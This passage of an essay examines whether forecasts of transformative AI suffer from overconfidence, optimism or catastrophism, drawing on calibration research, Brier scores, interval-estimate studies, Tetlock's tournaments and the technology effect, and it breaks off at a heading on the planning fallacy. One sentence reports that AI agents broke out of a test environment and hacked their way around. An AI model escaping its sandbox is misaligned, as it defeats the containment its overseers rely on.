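# Overconfidence and Catastrophic Thinking in Forecasts of Transformative Technology

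## What it means for a forecast to be biased

Forecasts of a new technology cover when it will arrive and how it will affect people. Researchers have made such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and psychologists have run experiments since the 1970s on the mistakes people make when they judge uncertain quantities. Both are now relevant to forecasting *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, ideally with a probability for each year.

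The definition of transformative AI specifies how large the change is but not how fast it happens. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) counts electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal". *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the faster change that many people who work on AI safety expect, in which AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, quickly outdo the ablest humans at almost every mental task, and remake the world very shortly afterwards. As Williams points out, each of these claims combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale, so a forecaster can be right about where AI is heading and wrong by decades about the pace. Survey researchers often ask about narrower targets, such as machines that outperform humans at every task.

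Critics accuse AI developers and enthusiasts of overconfidence, of being too sure that the technology will work and that they can manage it. In *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz suggests that many technology executives overestimate how well their fortunes and bunkers protect them, and that people's wishes colour their predictions. People who warn that AI could wipe out humanity are accused of catastrophism. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) calls most of their scenarios "preposterous". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) writes of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", though he accepts that AI carries many real risks. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) comes close to making both charges against the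 same people in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, where he writes that insiders' predictions have mostly been wrong and that work in the industry makes them less reliable.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, as saying there is "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. That timing is an outlier even among people who fear extinction, according to the magazine.

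*Catastrophism* is a readiness to expect disaster beyond what the evidence supports, so a high estimate is not catastrophist merely because it is high. For example, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports that the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will cause human extinction between one in five and one in three. Whether that estimate is catastrophist depends on whether the evidence supports a lower one.

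The charges of overconfidence and catastrophic thinking are psychological claims that researchers can test. If developers are overconfident, events they call nearly certain will fail to happen more often than their stated probabilities imply. If the people who warn of disaster are catastrophists, the disasters they expect will happen less often than they say. Their estimates will also rise when someone describes a danger more vividly without adding evidence, which a short experiment can check.

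### Error, noise and bias

*Error* is the distance between a judgement and the truth. *Noise* is the part of error that scatters to either side of the truth, and *bias* is the part that consistently falls on the same side.

Suppose a technology arrives in 2030. Four forecasters had said 2024, 2025, 2025 and 2026. Their average is five years early and they barely disagree, so they have a large bias and little noise. Four others had said 2022, 2027, 2033 and 2038. Their average is exactly right, so as a group they have no bias, but they are all over the place. Statisticians square each miss and take the average, and the result always splits into two parts:

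mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. For the early guessers this comes to 25 + 0.5 = 25.5. For the scattered ones it is 0 + 36.5 = 36.5. The unbiased group did worse, and a critic who shows that a set of forecasts has no bias has not yet shown that it is any good. Bias does have one nasty property of its own, which is that averaging many people's guesses cancels noise and leaves a shared bias where it was.

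Psychologists use the word similarly. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) adopts a definition in which a cognitive bias *reliably* distorts people's picture of reality. Some biases can push estimates either up or down. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so a film about killer robots can raise someone's estimate of the danger, while the lack of any remembered human extinction can lower it. El Cronista's *¿El fin de la humanidad por culpa de la IA?* gives an everyday case of the second effect, noting that AI agents recently broke out of a test environment and hacked their way around but left the reader's own inbox alone.

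A single missed forecast is weak evidence of bias. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it does not happen, 90% may still have been the right figure, since one such event in ten should fail to happen. In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) relies on one miss to dispute the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. According to Cantrill, Hinton predicted in 2016 that radiology would be gone by 2021 and said that nobody should train more radiologists. Cantrill thinks Hinton went wrong because he did not know how much radiologists do besides reading images. That is a fair reason to discount Hinton's forecasts about other people's jobs, but it does not establish a bias, which is a pattern across many forecasts. Overestimating AI's ability to replace radiologists is also quite different from expecting it to kill everyone.

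In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander comes closer to showing a pattern of error by Pinker. He recounts that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would become much more capable. Each time the models improved, and GPT-4 managed the simple sums that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had got wrong. Three errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias than one. But an opponent chose these examples, they all concern a single trend, and nobody can score a remark such as "I doubt it will improve exponentially" as a probability.

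Critics can also wrongly count a forecast as a miss. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, is named after its authors' modal (most likely) year. Their median years, by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later, as Pinker acknowledges. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less considers 2027 the most likely year, but still sees an 85% chance that the event will not happen then.

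### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Checking calibration requires collecting many forecasts, grouping them by stated probability, and counting how many in each group came true.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, turns a record into one number. In the form most forecasters use today, one takes the stated probability *p* of each event as a number between 0 and 1, subtracts the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares the difference, and averages over all *N* events:

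Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score averages the squared errors of a set of forecasts, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each and six happen. Each hit contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each miss 0.9² = 0.81, so her score is (0.06 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.33. If she had said 60% for all ten, each hit would have contributed 0.16 and each miss 0.36, for a score of 0.24. The difference, 0.09, is (0.9 − 0.6)², the square of the gap between her forecast and the share of events that happened. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than her 0.33.

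Calibration is only one part of forecasting skill. A forecaster who gives each of the ten events a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated on this set but hasn't distinguished the six that happen from the four that don't. One who gave 90% to those six and 10% to the other four would have a Brier score of 0.01.

If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 90% chance, six or fewer will happen only about one time in eighty, so a result of six is decent evidence of overconfidence. A result of eight would be weak evidence, since eight or fewer will happen about a quarter of the time. Ten forecasts about AI that all depend on whether progress continues are not independent. They can fail together, so as evidence they are closer to one forecast than to ten.

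### Too sure, too hopeful, too ready for disaster

Overconfidence is being too sure of any outcome, whether good, terrible or dull. Psychologists distinguish several kinds, including *overprecision*, which means giving ranges that are too narrow. *Optimism bias* is a systematic tendency to expect better outcomes than occur, and catastrophism is a tendency to expect worse ones. An optimist may still hold the expectation loosely, and a catastrophist may give disaster only a modest probability.

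A forecaster can be overconfident without predicting catastrophe. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira reports that Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host with techno-optimist views, expects AI to start improving itself within a year and gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one. Yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that no one system can take over because AI has many players and somebody has to pay for every data centre. That could justify a low probability but not zero, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero whatever anyone later observes.

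One person can make all three mistakes. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, recalls once giving a 90% chance to AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018. He calls that forecast "complete gibberish" because he had no basis for so tight a distribution. When he first thought about transformative technologies, he expected the largest benefits of all from AI, which gave him "not the least anxiety". After he had worked through the problems in detail, his estimate of the benefits was about the same, but he had become worried. So by his own account he was too sure, and his early calm came from hope more than analysis. His critics would add catastrophism, and whether they are right depends on the evidence about AI.

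One person can make all these errors at once. A founder might be certain that human-level AI will arrive within three years, that her own company's version will go very well, and that a rival's would cause human extinction. These judgements are consistent because they concern different events. They may also share a cause, since anyone who overestimates what a technology can do will tend to overestimate both its benefits and its harms. In one ending of *AI 2027*, which Pinker quotes, the AI cures most diseases and ends poverty before it exterminates everyone.

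### Reference classes and base rates

A critic who says an estimate is too high needs something to compare it with. A *reference class* is a set of similar past cases, and the *base rate* is how often the event happened among them. An insurer setting a driver's premium looks at how often drivers in the same city have accidents, then may narrow the set by age and type of car.

Choosing the reference class takes judgement. Yudkowsky cites a figure that 44% of new businesses survive four years, and adds in a footnote that it covers all businesses, including small restaurants. The founder of an internet company would want a narrower class, but a narrower class has fewer cases, which makes its rate less reliable. People also use base rates poorly when they have them. Early experiments suggested that people ignored base rates, and later reviews, which Davies and Roy-Stang summarise, found that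 people give them too little weight.

How dangerous AI looks depends mostly on the reference class a forecaster chooses. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have spent much of their careers on environmental predictions of apocalypse, groups AI doom with those failed prophecies, which makes the danger look slight. It concludes that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. Alexander reasons from successive generations of language models, each better than the last, and concludes that the default is continued improvement, which makes the danger look serious.

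In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the reference classes that others have tried for human extinction by AI, which are animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. They argue that the main uncertainty is whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and would lose control of it, and that none of these classes bears on that. They grant that how well an event fits a reference class is a matter of degree. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could still be classed as a failed negotiation or as a state leaving an international agreement. The question is whether extinction by AI is only harder to classify than the Greek case or has no useful reference class at all.

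If a technology falls outside the range of past cases, sceptics have no base rate either, so a confident forecast of 0.1% is no better supported than a confident forecast of 30%. Humanity's survival so far cannot supply a base rate of zero, because only a species that has survived can look back on its history.

### Why AI is a hard case

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check forecasts of when it will. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models drafted and staff checked, likewise notes that no forecaster has a track record on artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that do most economically valuable work at human level or better.

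Forecasts of transformative AI by 2020 were wrong, but a forecast of 2060 can't be proved wrong before then unless the technology arrives first. The forecasts that have failed so far were therefore all too early, and a list of them would look like a record of hype even if forecasters as a whole had no bias.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check for bias. The Irish Times reports that an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 at more than 10%. He therefore gave survival nearly 90%, while someone who said the risk was zero would have given it 100%. Survival would favour the forecast of zero over one of 10% by odds of only ten to nine, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to check. A predicted disaster that doesn't happen may also have been a real danger that people averted, because, as Sarma and colleagues note, forecasts alter the events they predict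 by attracting money or provoking regulation.

Published estimates of the danger differ widely. The Irish Times reports that nine forecasters in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. A study involving 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, arrived at 2.1% for one that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Both figures can be right only if almost all the danger comes after 2100. Véliz takes the spread as a sign that the forecasters are "clueless". It is certainly a sign of large error somewhere, but disagreement alone cannot show which side is biased.

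Researchers therefore have to infer bias, roughly, from related evidence such as laboratory judgements, forecasts about earlier technologies, and short-range AI forecasts that have come due. Sarma and colleagues warn that a person who is well calibrated on whether a model will pass a given test by next year may be badly calibrated on when AI will match people in general. AI researchers know the subject but mostly have no training in forecasting, while superforecasters are trained in forecasting but mostly don't know the subject. There are no data on whose view should be given more weight.

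Some of the best related evidence is also private. Four staff members of the research group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November 2026 METR concluded that AI development there was running, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whose recent statements are among the most alarmed, said that the debate most urgently needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", and a sceptic of rapid AI takeoff complained that the report was "missing too much".

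## Ranges that are too narrow

Much of the evidence on overconfidence comes from quizzes in which people answer factual questions and say how sure they are, and the experimenter compares their confidence with their results. Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different findings from this work: overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. Moore and Healy showed in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that the first two turn into underconfidence on some tasks, while overprecision hardly ever does.

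### Three kinds of overconfidence

*Overestimation* is thinking that one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. A student who thinks he got five questions right when he got three has overestimated his score. *Overplacement* is wrongly believing that one is better than other people, as when an average student expects the top mark in the class. *Overprecision* is being surer than the evidence allows, which leads to ranges that are too narrow. A student who says before each quiz that she is 90% sure of scoring between four and six, but is wrong on every third quiz, is overprecise. This is true even if her scores land above the range as often as below it.

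Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question trivia quizzes of varying difficulty. On the hard quizzes, the students got an average of 0.71 questions right but believed they had got 1.50. Yet they underrated themselves by 1.36 points relative to a randomly chosen earlier participant. Both errors reversed on the easy quizzes, where the students scored 8.86 on average, thought they had scored 8.64, and overrated themselves by 0.48 points relative to the other participant.

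This can happen without vanity. Before a quiz, the students expected to get about five questions right. If a student feels she got only one right on a hard quiz, she knows that feeling is unreliable, so she guesses a little closer to five, say two. She knows even less about how other people did, so she guesses closer still to five for them, say three. If everyone did get about one right, she has overestimated her own score and also ranked herself too low. Moore and Healy think the same tendency to guess towards the middle explains why people overestimate small risks, such as their chance of dying in the coming year, and still believe they are safer than their peers.

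Overprecision did not reverse with the difficulty of the quiz. The students had to spread 100% across the eleven possible scores, under a payment rule that earned them most if they stated their honest beliefs. For each guess, Moore and Healy then found the range of scores to which the student had given a total probability closest to 90%. On average, students were 90.5% confident that the true score fell within these ranges, but it did so only 73.1% of the time. The gap appeared on easy, medium and hard quizzes, and in guesses about other people's scores as well as their own. Moore and Healy admit that their theory has little to say about the cause.

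Knowing more made the students' ranges much more reliable. The ranges contained the true value 55.1% of the time before the students had seen a quiz and 85.6% of the time just after they had taken it. Someone forecasting when transformative AI will arrive is much more like a student who hasn't seen the quiz.

### Counting the misses

In the usual test, which is simpler than Moore and Healy's, the experimenter asks a person for a range that they are, say, 98% sure contains the answer, with a 1% chance that the truth lies below it and a 1% chance that it lies above. On a hundred such questions, a well-calibrated person should miss about twice.

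Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran an early test with general-knowledge questions, such as how many eggs the United States produced in a year. They collected 1,000 ranges that people were supposed to be 98% sure contained the true value. According to Yudkowsky, 426 of the true values fell outside, when about 20 should have. Alpert and Raiffa then tried stronger wording on three more groups of 35 people each. The group asked for bounds of 99.9% confidence missed 40% of the time, the group asked for a "minimum" and a "maximum" missed 47%, and the group asked for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values missed 38%. The stronger wording evidently did not lead people to give wide enough ranges. Another group cut its misses from 34% to 19% after feedback and a long lesson on calibration, but that was still almost ten times the expected 2%.

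Professionals are overconfident too. Yudkowsky describes a study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven missed. If the engineers had been calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128, but they were judging the same embankment and may have shared one misconception. A study of 1,531 patients with a cough is better evidence because it has many separate cases. Doctors gave the patients they thought most likely to have pneumonia an average probability of 88%, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it, so the doctors were too sure of a bad outcome.

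Extreme odds are the least trustworthy. In another experiment that Yudkowsky reports, people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. They were reasonably well calibrated at odds of 3 to 1 or lower, but they were right only 73% of the time at 100 to 1 and 90% of the time at a million to one or more. Yudkowsky exempts odds calculated from good records or a well-tested model, such as the odds of winning a lottery. Nobody has either for extinction by AI, so the exemption doesn't cover odds of a million to one against it.

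In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people to give ranges for numbers such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The correct answers fell inside the ranges much less often than people said they would. People were much less overconfident when choosing between two possible answers.

Soll and Klayman also separated two reasons why people's ranges miss too often. The ranges are too narrow on average, and their width varies, which causes misses even if the average width is right. Suppose half of a person's 80% ranges are half as wide as they should be, and the other half are one and a half times as wide. On a normal curve, the narrow ones will contain the true value 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, for an average of 71% instead of 80%, because widening a range that is already wide gains little. Soll and Klayman found that variation caused some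 of the misses, but narrowness had a larger effect. Given what people knew, their ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

The tendency persists. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They classified roughly 70% of the cells correctly, but almost half of their early estimates were either at most 10% or at least 90%.

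### Why people give narrow ranges

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number and not move far enough from it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, and paying people for accuracy did not shrink the difference. Yudkowsky applies this to experts who give a best guess before their bounds. He says they move outwards from the guess until the values begin to sound improbable, and stop too soon.

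If ranges are too narrow because people anchor on their own best guess, then people who write that guess down first should give narrower ranges than people who don't. Block and Harper (1991) tested this in *Overconfidence in Estimation* and found that writing down one's own guess first reduced overconfidence. Anchoring is well established for numbers that come from outside, such as one spun on a wheel, but it is a weaker explanation of why people trust their own guesses too much.

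Searching for confirming reasons may also make ranges too narrow. In Peter Wason's experiment, which Yudkowsky also describes, people had to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by testing as many other triplets as they liked. Someone who suspected "numbers that go up by two" would try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fitted, and confidently announce the rule. The real rule was any three numbers in ascending order, and only 21% of people found it. A forecaster who has settled on 2038 can likewise collect reasons for 2038 and never ask what would have to happen for the answer to be 2029 or 2060. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1980 that people became better calibrated when they had to write down reasons against their answers, as this explanation predicts.

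In the blog post *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author propose a third cause, which is that people want their guesses to be informative as well as true. A guest who says she will arrive "between five and eight" is almost sure to be right, but her answer doesn't help the cook plan. A narrow range rules out more possibilities, so people who are used to being helpful give narrow ranges regardless of the confidence level the experimenter asks for.

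Several odd results fit this account. People give ranges of about the same width whether the experimenter asks for 50%, 90% or even 99% confidence. In one experiment, people estimated on average that six of their own ten 90% ranges were correct. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a similar result by Karl Teigen and Magne Jørgensen, whose participants gave 90% ranges and then expected them to be right perhaps half the time. The people in these experiments had given ranges they were only about 50% or 60% sure of, which the experimenters then marked as 90% ranges.

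Commenters on the post replied that people who understand what a 90% range is but give a 50% range are making a mistake, even if the habit is sensible in everyday conversation. Mandelkern's co-author answered that most studies don't pay people for accuracy, and that doing so is harder than it looks. If the experimenter rewards people for being right on exactly nine ranges out of ten, participants can earn the reward by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one.

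Moore and Healy's experiment is a good test of this reply. Their participants did not state ranges, so nothing in the question rewarded a narrow answer, and the payment rule favoured honesty. The 90% ranges derived from their answers still contained the true answer only 73% of the time. That is much better than the 40% to 60% that Mandelkern and his co-author give as typical when people are asked directly for ranges, so the wish to be informative may explain a large part of the usual result, but it can't explain all of it.

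### Hard questions and awkward formats

Some psychologists suspect that experimenters created much of the overconfidence they found by choosing tricky questions. If a quiz asks which of two cities is larger, and the experimenter has picked pairs where the more famous city is smaller, sensible people will be confident and wrong. When researchers draw questions at random from a familiar set, overconfidence shrinks. Moore and Healy point out that a random draw includes easy questions, on which people tend to underestimate themselves, so the two errors partly cancel.

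This is a strong objection to studies in which people choose an answer and say how sure they are of it. Moore and Healy put about three quarters of the research on overestimation in this category. They add that being too sure of an answer in these studies is both overestimation and overprecision, so the results can't separate the two. The objection is weaker against studies that ask for ranges, since the quiz-takers' ranges were too narrow on easy quizzes as well.

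The format of the question matters more. An experimenter can ask for one 80% range, or separately for a low number that the true value has a 90% chance of exceeding and a high number that it has a 90% chance of falling below. The two requests are logically the same, but in one comparison that Mandelkern and his co-author cite, single ranges contained the true value 39% of the time and pairs of separate bounds 57%. Soll and Klayman found the same pattern and, according to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), suggested that giving two separate estimates makes people draw on more evidence.

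In *Subjective Probability Intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) had people judge how likely it was that given ranges contained the truth, and overconfidence almost vanished. A paper by Winman and colleagues explains this by supposing that people recall a handful of similar cases and treat them as typical of all such cases. Someone who remembers four comparable projects, which took 5, 7, 8 and 11 years, might give "5 to 11" as a range that a new project is nearly certain to fall in. If the new project is drawn from the same pool, it has a two in five chance of being the shortest or longest of the five, and so of falling outside the range. But if someone else proposes a range, the share of remembered cases inside it is, on average, neither too high nor too low an estimate of the chance that the range is right.

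This favors forecasts that people give as probabilities for stated years over a commentator's claim that AI will match humans "between 2030 and 2035". It also means that a miss rate measured with one format can't be assumed to hold for another. Alpert and Raiffa found that 43% of answers fell outside the ranges, but they used general-knowledge questions and one way of asking them. Forecasters who give probabilities year by year may do a good deal better.

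### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a test of forecasts about future events, rather than quiz answers about known facts. From the 1980s to 2003, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probabilities from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth or a party's share of seats would go up, go down or stay about the same. The experts did little or no better than someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance. Events they called impossible, or nearly so, happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called sure things did not happen.

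Tetlock found that how experts reasoned mattered much more than whether they were on the left or the right, or optimists or pessimists. He borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between "hedgehogs", who know one big thing, and "foxes", who know many small ones. Hedgehogs fitted events to a single theory and gave more extreme probabilities. They were worse calibrated than foxes, and worst of all on long-range forecasts in their own subject. They predicted a few upheavals that others missed, but also raised many false alarms. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs but less accurate than simple statistical rules.

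An AI expert who attributes every development to exponential progress and one who attributes every development to hype are both reasoning like hedgehogs. Tetlock's results are a reason to trust both less when they predict dates decades away, but they do not show which expert is further from the truth. His results also come from forecasts about politics and economics, made by experts who had little reason to practise giving probabilities.

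Forecasters can do much better. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), Moore, Swift, Tetlock and colleagues studied a three-year tournament in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of events in world politics. The forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points, mostly in their most confident forecasts. As news came in, their confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

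One reason for the difference is that the tournament asked for the probabilities of stated events, a format that produces less overconfidence than ranges even in the laboratory. The organisers also designed the questions and the way people worked together to improve the forecasts. Most importantly, the outcomes became known while the tournament was running, so participants found out how they had done. These results suggest that the overconfidence seen in the laboratory can be reduced, but a forecaster of transformative AI gets no such feedback, and her forecast may run for decades.

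Knowing the subject is not enough to prevent overconfidence either. McKenzie and colleagues (2008), in a paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked information technology professionals and students in San Diego about the computer industry and the students' university, so each group was expert on only one topic. When people knew the subject, they centred their ranges closer to the true answer but also made them narrower, so the ranges contained the answer about as often as when they didn't.

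### Forecasts of energy costs

Technology experts also give ranges that are too narrow. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) write in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts find many of them seriously overconfident, with the real values too often outside the forecast ranges.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They also made forecasts with two simple models, Wright's law and a generalized form of Moore's law, starting each forecast from a past year. Wright's law assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, four doublings reduce the cost to 41% of its starting level (0.8⁴). The generalized Moore's law assumes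 that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year.

The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs more often than the experts' did, and their middle estimates were closer. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again mostly narrower than the models'. Yet every method, including the models, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The forecasters were therefore both overconfident and too pessimistic about how fast costs would fall, whereas critics of technological hype would expect them to be too optimistic.

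Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies, markets and social pressure changed the whole energy sector at once. That would make the six technologies partly one case, like the engineers' embankment. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns that the study covered one period and a set of related technologies, and that more research is needed. The result is good evidence that experts' ranges were too narrow, but weaker evidence that technology forecasts in general underestimate the pace of change. Cost is also easier to define than human-level ability.

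### Widening an AI timeline

Suppose a forecaster's median date for transformative AI is 2038 and her 80% range is 2032 to 2044. On a normal curve, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the median. Her range extends six years on each side, so her standard deviation is 6 / 1.28, or about 4.7 years.

Suppose that ranges like hers contain the true value only half the time, a rate between the 39% and 57% found in the comparison of formats. Then 2032 to 2044 is a 50% range. Half of a normal curve lies within 0.674 standard deviations of the middle, so the corrected standard deviation is 6 / 0.674 = 8.9 years, which is 1.9 times as large. The table shows the resulting chances of an early and a late arrival, and how they change if her ranges are better or worse than that. The 77% row applies the tournament's gap of three points, and the 39% row uses the rate for the worst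 format.

| How often her 80% ranges hold the truth | Standard deviation | Corrected 80% range | Chance before 2030 | Chance after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (as she claims) | 4.7 years | 2032 to 2044 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 77% | 5.0 years | 2032 to 2044 | 5% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 8.9 years | 2027 to 2049 | 18% | 9% |
| 39% | 11.8 years | 2023 to 2053 | 25% | 15% |

If her ranges contain the true date half the time, the chance of arrival before 2030 rises from about 4% to 18%, and the chance of arrival after 2050 from about 0.5% to 9%. People could quote the first change alone to argue for urgent action, or the second alone to argue that the worry is premature. The median is still 2038, so correcting for overprecision favours neither early nor late dates, but it does make arrival before 2030 and arrival after 2050 both worth preparing for.

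The curve is a simplification, and it breaks down at the early end because the widest range in the table begins in 2023, which has passed. If transformative AI has not arrived by the start of 2027, the forecaster has to spread the 11% that the curve with a standard deviation of 8.9 years gives to earlier dates over the remaining years. Her chance of arrival before 2030 then falls back to about 9%, her chance of arrival after 2050 becomes 10%, and her median moves to 2039. This small shift would happen to anyone who learned that the early years had passed without transformative AI.

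Forecasters also can't look up the right amount of widening. The psychologist Jon Baron, whose comments appear in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), says he does not know this literature very well, but that its general drift is that the problem is psychological and no mathematical correction will work consistently. The factor of 1.9 in the example is right for a forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the true value half the time. A forecaster who has already allowed for her overconfidence would make her ranges too wide by applying it.

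## Optimism about new technology and one's own projects

Forecast ranges that are too narrow miss in both directions, but a forecaster who hopes for a technology, or is building it, may miss mostly in one direction, by expecting it to arrive sooner or work better than it does. Psychologists have found this error most clearly in people's predictions about their own projects. The evidence that people are too hopeful about technology in general is weaker.

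### The technology effect

Successful inventions change daily life and people remember them, while most failures disappear without much notice. Clark, Robert and Hampton (2016) argue in *The Technology Effect* that years of this teach people to link technology with success, so they expect anything described as technological to succeed. They tested this in three studies.

In the first, 63 undergraduates each made six decisions about how to divide an imaginary $100,000 between a bank deposit that paid a guaranteed 5% a year and shares in some industry, which would return 6.5% on average but might lose money. Only the industry changed between decisions, and the stated odds for the shares stayed the same. Other students had rated three of the industries as high technology, such as nanotechnology or aerospace, and the other three were industries like restaurants or insurance. The undergraduates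 put 43.2% of their money into shares when the industry was high technology and 38.7% when it was not.

Nearly all of that gap came from the half of the students who saw graphs of share prices rising steeply over two years. They put 46.1% into technology and 38.4% into the rest. Students who saw nearly flat graphs put in 40.5% and 38.9%. So a good past record made technology more attractive, but not restaurants. Another 84 students divided money among five technology industries and five others, and gave technology 60%. That is half a standard deviation above an even split, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

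However, the proportion of money students put into an investment does not directly measure how likely they thought it was to succeed. Some students may have picked nanotechnology because it is more interesting than insurance. The shares in the first experiment also paid more on average than the deposit, so students who bought more of them took more risk for a higher average return.

The second study asked 143 students to imagine working for a mining company and to claim part of a stock of metal that they shared with four strangers. If the five claims exceeded the stock, everyone got nothing. Otherwise each student won sweets in proportion to their claim, so a large claim was a bet that the stock would grow. Clark and colleagues gave the chance of growth as either 20% or 50%. They told some students that growth depended on new solar technology, others that it depended on swarm robotics (many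 small robots working together), and the rest that it depended on random fluctuations in mining. The table shows the average claim in each case.

| What growth depended on | Claim at a 20% chance | Claim at a 50% chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm robotics | 14.6 | 25.7 | 20.1 |
| Solar technology | 15.9 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Random fluctuations | 17.2 | 17.4 | 17.3 |

Clark and colleagues attribute the high claims for swarm robotics to its unfamiliarity. Solar panels have become ordinary, so people judge them on what they know about them, but people still see swarm robotics as "technology" in the abstract, which they associate with success.

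The data support this only in part. At a 20% chance, students claimed the least when the technology was swarm robotics, so unfamiliarity alone did not make them hopeful. The average gap of 3.5 units between swarm robotics and solar is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes the direction of the difference in advance. On the usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. When Clark and colleagues asked 33 other students how likely each technology was to succeed, solar scored 4.6 out of 5 and swarm robotics only 2.4. They count the low rating for swarm robotics in their favour, because the effect appeared despite it. But forecasters also have to judge directly how likely a technology is to succeed, and on that question the students were less hopeful about the unfamiliar one.

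In the third study, students sorted words on a computer as fast as they could. In an implicit association test like this, people usually sort faster when two ideas they connect share a key. Nearly all the students were faster when "technology" shared a key with "success" than with "failure": 58 of 60 in a version with the names of industries, and 49 of 53 in a version with products such as lasers and hammers. The average scores were 0.68 and 0.53, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. This is good evidence that the students mentally linked technology with success, but the link may simply be accurate, since much technology has succeeded.

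All the participants were students, playing for imaginary money or sweets. No independent group appears to have published a replication. The closest study is Li, Miller and colleagues' *The effects of tool comparisons when estimating the likelihood of task success* (2021), which gave 71 students simple tools for simple tasks, such as a ball for knocking over a stake. A second person, secretly working for the experimenters, held a better or worse version of the same tool. The students put their own chance of success at 63% on average when the other tool was worse and at 50% when it was better, though their own tool never changed. This is a different error from the technology effect, but AI forecasters could easily make it. A new model looks more capable of doing a lawyer's job next to last year's model, although the job is no easier.

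### The planning fallacy

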